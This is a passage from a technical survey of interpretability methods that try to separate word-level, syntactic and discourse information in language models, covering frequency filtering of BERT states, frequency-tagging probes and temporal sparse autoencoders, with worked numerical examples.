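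Demberg and colleagues found that annotators from the two frameworks almost always agreed on the sense of "while", so these labels are much more reliable than those that separate contrast from concession after "but". Researchers can therefore separate the word from the relation at least some of the time, though a study would have to balance the surrounding words, which differ between the two sentences, over many examples. Dependence between levels rules out a method that forces every component into exactly one level, but a method that lets a component belong to several levels is still possible.

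### Effects that do not add up

Suppose researchers can remove lexical information and discourse information from a model separately. They give it "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is" and measure how far its score for "closed" drops. These numbers are invented:

- without lexical information, the score drops by 1.0
- without discourse information, it drops by 1.0
- without both, it drops by 1.2

If the effects simply added up, the last figure would be 2.0. The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate ones is the interaction:

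interaction = 1.2 − (1.0 + 1.0) = −0.8

A popular way to divide the 1.2 units is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It takes the contributions in every possible order and averages them. If lexical information goes first, its removal costs 1.0. If it goes second, after discourse information, it costs only the remaining 0.2:

lexical share = (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6

By the same calculation the discourse share is also 0.6, so the two shares add up to exactly 1.2. This is fair in the sense that neither level benefits from the order of removal. But very different models would get the same shares:

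| Invented case | Remove lexical | Remove discourse | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Independent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Each can replace the other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

In the first case, each kind of information alone raises the score by only 0.2, and most of the effect requires both. That would make sense for "closed", since a contrast or a canteen alone leaves many possible continuations, but a contrast between hunger and a canteen leaves fewer. In the third case, removing one kind barely changes the score because the other makes up for it. A study that removed one level at a time would therefore find both levels important in the first case and unimportant in the third.

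A negative interaction has other possible explanations. Both removals may delete some of the same numbers from the hidden state, such as those that encode "but", leaving little for the second to delete. Or the score may have reached its minimum. The interaction can also depend on the scale used for the score. Suppose each removal halves the probability of "closed", so that it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after either one and to 0.2 after both. The combined drop is 0.6, less than the separate drops' total of 0.8, so the interaction is negative. On a log scale, each removal lowers the score by 1 bit and both together lower it by 2 bits, so the interaction is zero.

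*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) devotes a chapter to methods for measuring interactions, and evaluates them on natural sentences and on formal languages, where the rules are known in advance. Testing every combination of three levels takes only 2³ = 8 conditions, including the one with nothing removed, but ten separate properties would need 1,024.

When effects are non-additive, a method that reports one share per level cannot in principle describe the interaction between levels. This holds even if the method splits the hidden state into parts that sum exactly, because the later layers are nonlinear and the parts' effects on the output may not sum. Reporting the separate and combined effects side by side avoids the problem.

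### What a successful method must deliver

A joint or cross-level method would have to meet these requirements:

1. It uses one unit for all levels, preferably the token, or shows that its conclusions hold under more than one pooling rule.
2. It reports a baseline for every score and measures effects at all levels on the same scale, such as bits of next-token loss.
3. It names the discourse framework behind its labels and checks the main result with a second framework or with broad classes of relation.
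4. It includes tests that change the word but keep the relation, and tests that change the relation but keep the word.
5. If it is a joint analysis, its parts add up to the original activations, it reports what is left over, and it allows a part to serve several levels.
6. If it is a cross-level analysis, it removes levels both separately and together, reports the interaction, and compares the effects with those of random removals of the same size.
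7. Its findings at one level can count against its findings at another. He and colleagues ask for this kind of mutual constraint between Marr's levels, where an inconsistency is a reason to investigate further, and linguistic levels need it just as much.

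## Separating spans by the frequency of activation changes

Probes leave most of a hidden state unassigned. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, avoided this by splitting all of BERT's hidden states into parts that change quickly or slowly along a text. The parts add up exactly to the original, so this is a joint analysis, but it sorts by span rather than linguistic level.

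### One neuron as a signal

Take one of the 768 numbers in BERT's hidden state, which Tamkin and colleagues call a neuron, and write down its value at every token. The result is a sequence x(0), …, x(N−1), like a sound recording with one sample per token. The discrete cosine transform compares this sequence with N cosine waves, from a flat line (k = 0) to one that changes direction at nearly every token (k = N−1). The weight of wave k is

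f(k) = Σ x(n) · cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k], summed over n from 0 to N−1

Here are two invented neurons on a text of four tokens. The first alternates and the second changes once, halfway through:

| Wave | Its values at the four tokens | Weight for 3, 1, 3, 1 | Weight for 3, 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8 |
| k = 1 | 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92 | 1.08 | 2.61 |
| k = 2 | 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
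| k = 3 | 0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38 | 2.61 | −1.08 |

For example, the 1.08 is 3 × 0.92 + 1 × 0.38 − 3 × 0.38 − 1 × 0.92. Apart from the flat wave, the alternating neuron's largest weight is on the fastest wave, and the other neuron's is on the slowest.

The inverse transform rebuilds the sequence from the weights:

x(n) = f(0)/N + (2/N) · Σ f(k) · cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k], summed over k from 1 to N−1

To filter a neuron, one sets some weights to zero before inverting the transform. For example, if the neuron's activations are 3, 1, 3, 1, keeping only the first weight, 8, gives 8/4 = 2 at every token. Keeping all the other weights gives 1, −1, 1, −1. The two results sum to the original activations.

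Tamkin and colleagues divided the 512 waves for a 512-token text into five bands. The periods they list (tokens per full cycle) don't match their formula. They give wave 8 a period of 32 tokens, but the cosine in the formula completes a cycle every 2N/k tokens, which is 128 for N = 512 and k = 8.

| Band | Their example of a unit | Waves (k) | Printed period | Period from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
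| HIGH | Word | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 |
| MID-HIGH | Clause | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| MID | Sentence | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| MID-LOW | Paragraph | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| LOW | Document | 0–1 | 256 or more | 1,024, and the flat wave |

The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the filters use wave numbers, not periods. It also affects the labels less than one might expect. For example, a neuron whose activation is high throughout one 20-token sentence and low throughout the next has a period of 40 tokens, which falls in the band labelled "sentence".

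### Probing the filtered states

Tamkin and colleagues filtered the activations of every neuron in BERT into frequency bands and trained a linear probe on each band. Each probe used a single token's filtered vector to predict the word's part of speech in newspaper text, the dialogue act of the surrounding utterance (such as an apology or a hedge) in telephone conversations, or the topic of the whole message in a collection from 20 internet newsgroups.

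Word classes were easiest to predict from the HIGH band, dialogue acts from MID and topics from LOW. Predicting masked words, the task BERT was trained on, gave a pattern much like that for word classes, which suggests that it is mostly a local task. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Spectral Probing*, repeated two of the experiments on slightly different versions of the data and obtained these accuracies:

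| What the probe receives | Word class | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered states | 95.8% | 41.3% |
| HIGH | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| MID-HIGH | 48.6% | 5.6% |
| MID | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| MID-LOW | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| LOW | 21.9% | 71.2% |

Part of this separation follows from arithmetic, although it looks striking compared with guessing among 20 newsgroups, which would be right about 5% of the time. Suppose a neuron's activations are 3, 1, 3, 1 in a message about hockey and 7, 5, 7, 5 in one about space. The averages distinguish the topics perfectly, but removing the flat wave subtracts the average and leaves 1, −1, 1, −1 for both messages. More generally, the activations in any band that lacks the flat wave sum to zero over the text, so a linear probe's average score for a topic is the same in every message. Such a probe can hardly succeed at predicting a label that stays constant throughout a message,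 whatever BERT represents.

The increase from 41.3% to 71.2% probably comes from averaging, which makes topics easier to probe regardless of what the model represents. The LOW band is little more than the average over the message, so the probe at each token effectively gets information from the whole text.

A probe recovers 90.6% of word classes from the HIGH band alone, so BERT's information about word class depends little on the slow components. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining errors occur where neighbouring words have the same class, as in strings of numbers or lists of nouns.

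### The prism layer

A filter can also be built into the model. Tamkin and colleagues added what they call a prism layer after BERT's last layer. It divides the 768 neurons into five groups of 153 or 154 and lets each group keep only one frequency band. They then continued BERT's training on Wikipedia text for 50,000 steps so that the model could move information into the groups that could carry it. For comparison, they gave an unmodified BERT the same extra training.

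| Probing task | BERT | BERT with prism layer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Dialogue acts | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Word class | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The groups largely specialised. The slowest group alone scored 45.1% on topics and 16.8% on word classes, while the fastest scored 5.3% on topics and 84.1% on word classes. Placing a prism layer after every BERT layer gave 45.2% on topics and worked less well than placing a single one at the end, possibly because the model lost information that later layers needed.

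The prism layer appears to do worse on topics than simply filtering ordinary BERT, which gave 71.2% when Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeated the experiment. This comparison is rough because the data differ. The prism layer's advantage is that one vector can be used for all three tasks.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the model's predictions by masking 100 consecutive tokens in the middle of a text, which forced the model to rely on distant words. The version with the prism layer gave the missing tokens higher probabilities than ordinary BERT did. This is better evidence than a probe score that the model uses slow information. But the researchers had rebuilt this model to use it, so the experiment can't show how ordinary BERT uses the slow parts of its hidden states.

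### Letting the probe choose the frequencies

Five fixed bands are crude, and a task may need frequencies from several of them, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained the filter together with the probe. Each of the 512 frequencies gets a weight between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and training adjusts the weights to improve accuracy. For shorter texts, the method shrinks the filter to fit.

On English topics, the learned filter kept almost only the slowest frequencies and scored 72.1%, slightly above the LOW band. On word classes, it kept a good deal of the slower frequencies as well as the fast ones and scored 95.9%, level with the unfiltered states and 5 points above the HIGH band.

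They then applied the method to multilingual BERT with seven tasks in German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. These are the average accuracies:

| Task | What one label covers | Unfiltered | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | A word | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Grammatical relation | A word's link to its head | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Named entity | A word | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Whether an answer is correct | Question and answer | 62.9% | 67.1% |
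| Sentiment | A product review | 57.4% | 64.3% |
| Topic | A product review | 27.1% | 37.2% |
| Entailment or contradiction | Two sentences | 44.1% | 56.3% |

The first three tasks used a broad range of frequencies, with the emphasis shifting from high frequencies for word classes towards lower ones for named entities. The other four used mainly low frequencies, though checking answers also used some higher ones. Filters for the same task in different languages overlapped by 94% to 98%, even for Japanese and English.

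The filters for sentiment and topic overlapped almost completely. Both tasks used the same reviews, but that probably doesn't explain the overlap, because the filter for entailment, which came from different texts, also resembled the other two. The filters for word classes and grammatical relations overlapped less, even though those two tasks also shared texts. Some of the high overlap comes from the measure, which compares the filters weight by weight. The HIGH band contains 382 of the 512 weights, so two filters that both remove it already match on about three-quarters of their weights.

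### Moving to models that read left to right

The cosine transform suits BERT but not models that read left to right, because every weight f(k) is a sum over all positions in the text. If the last value in 3, 1, 3, 1 changes from 1 to 5, the average rises from 2 to 3, and the filtered value at the first token rises too.

In "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed", the filtered state at "hungry" therefore depends on the later "but", although the model's own state there cannot. A probe might then detect a contrast at "hungry" that the model had no information about at that point. The problem is worse for a causal test that puts the filtered states back into the network and measures its predictions, because each state would already contain some information about the tokens the model is supposed to predict. An ordinary prism layer would leak those tokens in the same way during training.

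A filter that uses only the current and earlier tokens avoids the leak. For example, a running average turns 3, 1, 3, 1 into 3, 2, 2.33, 2. Such a filter responds with a delay, since an average over the last hundred tokens shifts only gradually after the topic changes. Another option is to learn features with different timescales instead of fixing the frequencies in advance.

Leakage matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether a neuron follows a certain rhythm over a whole text. An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, asked this about six left-to-right models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They borrowed their design from a brain experiment by Ding and colleagues, which strings together four-word sentences made of two-word phrases:

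- dry fur / rubs skin
- fat rat / sensed fear

A neuron that follows phrases should repeat its pattern every two words, and one that follows sentences should repeat it every four words. An and colleagues recorded the activations of neurons in the feedforward networks and applied a Fourier transform, which is closely related to the cosine transform. They kept neurons whose repeating pattern was statistically significant and much stronger than in a control text with the words of each sentence shuffled.

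All six models had phrase neurons and sentence neurons. On Chinese text, these were most common in the middle layers of GPT-2, the early layers of the Gemma models and the later layers of the Llama models and GLM-4. Layers with many phrase neurons also had many sentence neurons, with correlations of 0.75 in GPT-2 and 0.89 to 0.99 in the other models. Recordings from inside the brains of 26 Chinese speakers showed no such correlation across regions. Phrases and sentences are both syntactic units, and the longest period in the main experiment is four words, so the method has not yet been extended to discourse.

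In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states in Llama 3.2 and other models varied more smoothly for simple repeating sequences of numbers than for chaotic ones. Smoothness here mainly means that tokens that attend strongly to each other have similar hidden states, however far apart they are, so a low frequency does not correspond to a long span. *FreqKV* (2025) uses the cosine transform to compress a model's stored keys and values rather than to interpret the model.

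In *FourierSampler*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. In the final hidden states for a short Python program, the tokens with the most low-frequency energy included "if", "elif" and "return", while function names and numbers had mostly high-frequency energy. He, Wang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency components capture the text's structure and high-frequency components capture its details.

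That is a broad conclusion to draw from two texts, the program and a mathematical derivation. The "slow" half of the spectrum also includes every period longer than about four tokens, so it covers far more than global structure. The practical result is better supported. Making the model LLaDA1.5-8B settle slow-frequency tokens first raised its average score on five mathematics and programming benchmarks from 46.9 to 50.9. However, a useful order for writing code need not match a division between linguistic levels.

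The nearest example of a causal test inside a left-to-right model involves images. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) removes the highest frequencies from the hidden states of image tokens at several depths in a language model. In models that receive the image as part of their input sequence, this selectively lowered performance on tasks such as reading text and charts. The same experiment on prose would need a filter restricted to earlier tokens, but it would measure how much the model relies on each frequency band, which the probing studies of BERT leave open.

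### Timescale is not linguistic level

The main objection to any of these models is that sorting by frequency does not separate lexical, syntactic and discourse information, because these levels do not each change at their own speed.

The connective "but" is only one token long, but it works at the discourse level. A neuron that responds only to "but" produces a single spike, and the cosine transform spreads that spike over all the waves. In a 512-token text, about three-quarters of the spike's energy falls in the HIGH band because that band contains three-quarters of the waves. The filter would therefore assign most of a discourse signal to the band labelled "word". A neuron that marked the same relation by staying active from "but" to the end of the paragraph would produce a slow signal.

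The frequency of syntactic signals varies just as much. A neuron that carries the subject's grammatical number until the verb gives a fast signal in "the canteen is" and a slow one when a long relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Even for word classes, the best case for a fast level, matching the accuracy of the unfiltered states requires some slow frequencies.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' results suggest that the filters partly reflect how labels are distributed across the tokens. In one of their examples, the first sentence is about having more than a job and the second is about not having one. Only a few words create the contradiction, but the experiment labels every token in both sentences "contradiction". A constant label favours a slow filter, as the arithmetic for topics shows, so the filter for entailment resembles those for topic and sentiment even though the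 three tasks require different knowledge. Labelling only the words that create the contradiction might produce a much faster profile.

The most direct evidence that a rhythm does not identify a level comes from *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (Frank and Yang, 2018). Frank and Yang took the sentences from Ding and colleagues' experiment and replaced each word with a fixed vector learned from the word's usual contexts. Nothing combined the words into phrases, yet the sequence of vectors had peaks at the rates of phrases and sentences, much like the brain recordings. In the English sentences, every second word is a noun and every fourth a verb, so word-level properties repeat at the phrase and sentence rates.

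An and colleagues designed their shuffled control to address this problem, but shuffling removes the regular spacing of verbs as well as the sentence structure. A neuron that responds only to verbs would have a four-word rhythm in the original text and lose it in the shuffled text, so it would count as a sentence neuron. Frank and Yang propose a more precise test that leaves verbs and adjectives in place and replaces the nouns with random words of other classes. This destroys the sentence structure but keeps the verbs recurring every four words, so only a neuron that depends on structure should lose its rhythm.

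Frank and Yang claim only that these peaks cannot prove the brain uses sentence structure, which it may still do. A model that builds phrases predicts similar peaks, and a later brain-recording study, *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension*, defends the structural explanation. Even if that explanation is right for the brain, the frequency of a peak isn't enough to infer a level of structure, because Frank and Yang's vectors have the peaks but contain no sentence structure.

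### Studying spans without linguistic labels

One reply is that spans are worth studying in their own right. In *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that discourse and narrative are hard to define and separate, and that spontaneous speech has no marked sentence or paragraph boundaries. We can define a frequency band without such boundaries and without choosing between rival theories of discourse.

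Researchers filtered BERT's activations for spoken stories into eight bands, from periods of 2–4 words to 256 words and more, and used each band to predict brain scans of nine people who both heard and read the stories. For each point in the brain, they estimated which timescale predicted its activity best. The estimates for reading and listening were correlated in every participant, at 0.34 to 0.58. The comparison required no labels for syntax or discourse because it tested whether the same timescales best predicted activity at the same points in the brain during reading and listening.

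The reply works for questions of that kind, but it doesn't support Chen and colleagues' further interpretation that short periods reflect clauses, intermediate ones sentence structure and long ones the meaning of paragraphs. In their main analysis, BERT received the stories one sentence at a time, so its activations could not represent relations between sentences. The slow bands could still track gradual changes in a story's vocabulary and subject matter. The results were similar when BERT received a rolling stretch of context instead, which supports the finding about timescales but also suggests that the finding does not depend on BERT connecting one sentence to the next.

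## Sparse features with different timescales

A frequency filter separates the fast and slow parts of a neuron's activations, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its slow part may not represent any single one of them. To separate them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Ordinary SAEs do not account for time, but three methods introduced since November 2025 do. These methods use only current and earlier tokens, so they suit models that read left to right.

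### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the hidden state x of one token and computes:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder's output f is a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the bias vectors b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

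The function σ sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest of the rest. Without this limit, the network could rebuild x from thousands of tiny contributions that nobody could interpret. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations at each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so a complicated token can have more than k active features and a simple one fewer.

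The hidden state at "canteen" might be written as 3.1 × "the word canteen" + 1.4 × "singular noun" + 0.9 × "food and eating" + an error (the numbers are invented). People, or more often another language model, write the quoted feature descriptions after looking at the texts that activate each feature most.

Most of the experiments below use two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs with about 16,000 features, of which about 20 are active per token. The training text comes from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, books and code. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE of this size explains about 95% of the variance in Pythia's hidden states and 75% in Gemma's. The features don't capture the remaining quarter of the variance in Gemma, so methods built on them can't assign it to a timescale.

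### Why training on single tokens may favour words

Researchers usually shuffle the hidden states before training, so the SAE receives each token without its neighbours. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked out what this kind of training assumes. The loss is a sum with one term per token, and no term connects the features z at one token with those at another. Minimising such a sum is mathematically the same as looking for the most probable features under a prior that is a product over tokens:

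P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

The SAE therefore assumes that the features at "closed" are independent of those at "canteen". It also assumes that every token needs a similar number of features, although Lubana and colleagues found that hidden states vary along more dimensions as a text goes on.

Data can outweigh a prior, so the proof leaves open the possibility that an SAE learns a slow feature. If an article about food leaves a trace of its topic in every hidden state, the encoder can detect "food" afresh at each token. However, this uses many activations for a small reduction in error. Suppose that a word's identity contributes a component of length 10 to the hidden state and the topic contributes one of length 2. Leaving out the identity adds 100 to the squared error, and leaving out the topic adds only 4. Over 200 tokens, a topic feature uses 200 activations to reduce the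 squared error by 800, while features for word identity use the same number to reduce it by 20,000. The topic's persistence does not lower the number of activations, because the SAE has to activate the feature again at every token.

### The evidence for a bias, and the rival explanation

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) searched a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and listed more than 50 features that respond specifically to the word "the". This duplication is striking, but the SAE has over 32,000 features, so the list is little evidence of what a typical feature is like.

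*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of features respond to at least one token on its own. In layer 8 of GPT-2, most features respond to at least one of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and the minority that respond to none tend to have more interesting meanings. This way of counting overstates the bias toward specific tokens, since a genuine "food" feature would also respond to "canteen" on its own. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how concentrated a feature's activity is and found that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features depended heavily on a few tokens, depending on the model, the layer and the text.

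Lubana and colleagues compared SAE features with the slow and fast halves of the activations' frequency spectrum. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, BatchTopK features scored 0.54 with the fast half and 0.35 with the slow half. Ordinary SAEs therefore lean towards fast information, though not exclusively.

The alternative explanation is that the SAE represents the hidden states accurately, and the hidden states themselves contain little besides the current word. *Tokenized SAEs* offers some support. Across all the models and layers it covers, hidden states closely resemble those the model produces for a single token without context, and the last token of the text is often nearly the best match. Bhalla and colleagues consider this explanation but say a fault in the SAEs is more plausible.

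Two results count against the strong version of the rival explanation. Lubana and colleagues could express up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state as a combination of the previous 500 hidden states, far more than the 22% or so that 500 random directions would capture of a vector with 2,304 numbers. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested whether a probe could identify the academic subject of a token's text from the features of an ordinary SAE. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.79 with all the features and 0.52 with a random 1% of them. The ordinary SAE had therefore kept the information about the subject but scattered it over many features, which is a less serious fault than losing it.

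Luo and colleagues also measured how long a feature's signal lasts in the hidden states after the feature fires. Let p be the strength of the hidden state along the feature's direction. The persistence after τ tokens is:

R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after firing − overall average p) / (average p when firing − overall average p)

If p averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature fires and 3 sixteen tokens later, then R(16) = (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A control used shuffled text, made by joining sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the continuity between sentences. Persistence fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural documents and as τ^−0.87 to τ^−0.92 in shuffled ones. At 64 tokens after firing, persistence is therefore about 26% of its one-token value in natural text, but only 2–3% in shuffled text.

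The control shows that persistence depends on the document and not just on the sentence. It does not show whether the model carries the information forward or related words keep appearing in the text. An article that mentions a canteen is likely to mention soup soon afterwards, and shuffling removes these later related words too. A further test found that adding earlier activations to the reconstruction removed at most 0.89% of the remaining error in Pythia and about 0.40% in Gemma. The effect is small but real, since it vanished when the activations came from shuffled documents.

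### Temporal SAEs: matching neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues start from the idea that topic and intent change slowly along a text while grammar changes from word to word. Their method extends Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. A Matryoshka SAE nests a small dictionary inside a larger one and trains the small one to rebuild the hidden state by itself. This pushes general features into the small dictionary and leaves details to the rest. In a Temporal SAE, the small dictionary holds the "high-level" features, 20% of the total, and the other 80% are "low-level":

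reconstruction loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖²

These terms alone would not make the high-level features slow, so Bhalla and colleagues add a contrastive loss. Each training batch contains N pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts. For pair i, let zᵢ be the high-level features at the later token and yᵢ those at the earlier one, and let s be their cosine similarity:

contrastive loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(zᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, yⱼ)]

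A second term does the same with the roles of z and y exchanged. The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens elsewhere. With two pairs and invented similarities, one token contributes:

| Similarity to its own neighbour | Similarity to the token from the other text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
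| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

In the bottom row, the same features are active everywhere. They are perfectly smooth but useless, and the comparison with other texts makes their loss high.

Temporal SAEs reconstruct hidden states about as well as the BatchTopK and Matryoshka baselines (94% of the variance against 95% in Pythia, and 75% against 75–76% in Gemma). To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues take each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state, so a lower number means a smoother feature. Luo and colleagues later trained Temporal SAEs themselves and repeated the measurement:

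| | Pythia, high-level | Pythia, low-level | Gemma, high-level | Gemma, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Temporal SAE, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The Gemma figures agree exactly, but the order is reversed in Pythia, and Luo and colleagues do not explain why. They also found that the two groups of features differed little in persistence. Even in the original results, the average over all features was about the same as for the baselines, so the contrastive loss had moved the jumps into the low-level group without reducing them overall.

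For probing, Bhalla and colleagues used the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They labeled each token with the question's subject to test semantics, the question it came from to test context, and its part of speech to test syntax. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than the baselines on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax.

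The paper's abstract claims that the method disentangles semantic from syntactic features. The appendix only partly supports this. The method gathers information about the topic into one group of features, but that group still contains grammatical information, since probes could find parts of speech equally well in the high-level and the low-level features.

Variations on the training show how much depends on the designer's choices. These are the changes in probing accuracy in Pythia, with probes that use five features:

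| Change to the Temporal SAE | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random one less than 25 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half of the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Replace the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on change | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Pairing tokens with more distant ones raised context accuracy by 0.11 and lowered syntax accuracy by 0.10. Accuracy on the subject of the question fell slightly, so the gain in context accuracy does not show that a longer range captures deeper meaning. The features had become better at distinguishing one question from another, which is possible from names, numbers or layout. Enlarging the high-level group had nearly the same effect without changing the range, so the gain may come as much from how the dictionary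 divides its capacity as from distance.

The high-level features also work better for steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes. Across 30 features in Gemma, Temporal SAEs balanced bringing in the intended concept with keeping the text coherent better than Matryoshka SAEs did. At high strength, a Temporal SAE feature for medical case reports still produced a description of a patient, while its Matryoshka counterpart produced a long string of repeated digits. Another group has since used Temporal SAEs to follow a mathematics model through training, in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

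*Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which proposes features for longer chunks of text, criticises the design of Temporal SAEs because they still learn to reproduce individual token states. The contrastive loss changes how features at neighbouring tokens relate, but each high-level feature still uses part of the sparsity budget at every token where it is active.

### Temporal Feature Analysis: subtracting what the context explains

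Lubana and colleagues divide the hidden state before looking for sparse features. At each token, their method writes it as a predictable part and a novel part, plus an error:

x_t ≈ D z_pred + D z_novel

D is a single dictionary that both parts share. The method works in three steps:

1. An attention module compares the current hidden state with all earlier ones and takes a weighted mixture of their codes. This gives z_pred, in which any number of features may be active.
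2. The method subtracts D z_pred from the hidden state.
3. An ordinary sparse encoder describes what remains: z_novel = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D z_pred)).

The assumption of independence from token to token now applies only to the novel part. The name "predictable" is slightly misleading, because the current hidden state helps to choose which earlier states to mix. The predictable part is therefore what the context can reconstruct once the current state is known, which is more than it could have forecast. If "closed" appears twice in a story, for example, the module can find the earlier "closed" and subtract much of it, even if nothing before the second one made the word likely.

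The method was trained on a billion hidden states from Gemma-2-2B and reconstructed text about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64–66%. This suggests that much of the predictable part stays nearly constant along a text. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow half of the frequency spectrum and 0.18 to the fast half, and for the novel part these scores were nearly reversed.

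The tests on larger structures are more informative. The researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, then compared the codes of every pair of tokens within each story. Predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while novel codes and ordinary SAE features showed little similarity in either case. In chat transcripts, the predictable codes also separated the user's words from the assistant's.

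They then compared 50 garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure, with unambiguous versions. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is the verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. Its unambiguous version is "The sailors man the boat". For the predictable part, the similarities between the codes for subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions, while for ordinary SAEs they changed sharply. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part captures the correct structure, but the result may have a simpler explanation. A code that changes slowly will be fairly insensitive to replacing "old" with "sailors", whether or not it represents the structure. A better test would keep the same words but change who does what, as in "The sailors thank the cooks" and "The cooks thank the sailors".

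Training can also fail. In Llama models, the novel part often took over the predictable part's role late in training. The researchers fixed this by switching from TopK to BatchTopK. About 80% of the way through a Llama model's layers, the predictable part did not dominate. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs might be the right tool for those layers.

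The attention module adds about a billion parameters. When Luo and colleagues trained the method on Gemma, it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. But they used half as much training data as the original experiment, which may have put such a large module at a disadvantage.

### Persistent SAEs: a decay rate for each feature

Luo and colleagues give every feature a memory. The encoder produces a sparse activation a(t) as usual, and the feature's state h(t) mixes it with the state from the previous token:

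h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1−λ)a(t)

The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from h(t) instead of a(t). Training adjusts each feature's λ along with the other parameters. If carrying a feature forward reduces the reconstruction error, its λ rises. This removes the disadvantage that a topic feature has in an ordinary SAE, because one activation can now contribute to several tokens.

For a feature that fires once with strength 1 and then stays silent, λ = 0.5 gives the states 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. With λ = 0.9 they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081. A slow feature therefore responds weakly to a single event and builds up when activations repeat. The state halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens:

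| λ | Half-life in tokens | Left after 256 tokens | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | None | Median feature in Pythia-160M |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | None | 95th percentile in Pythia-160M |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | Starting value in training |
| 0.9 | 7 | None | For comparison |
| 0.918 | 8 | None | Slowest Gemma feature among the published examples |
| 0.999 | 693 | 77% | Upper limit |

Training used sequences of 256 tokens, with every state starting at zero. Over that length, a feature at the upper limit would lose less than a quarter of its state. Even if it fired constantly, it would reach only 23% of its final value, so the SAE could learn hardly anything about a 693-token memory from these sequences.

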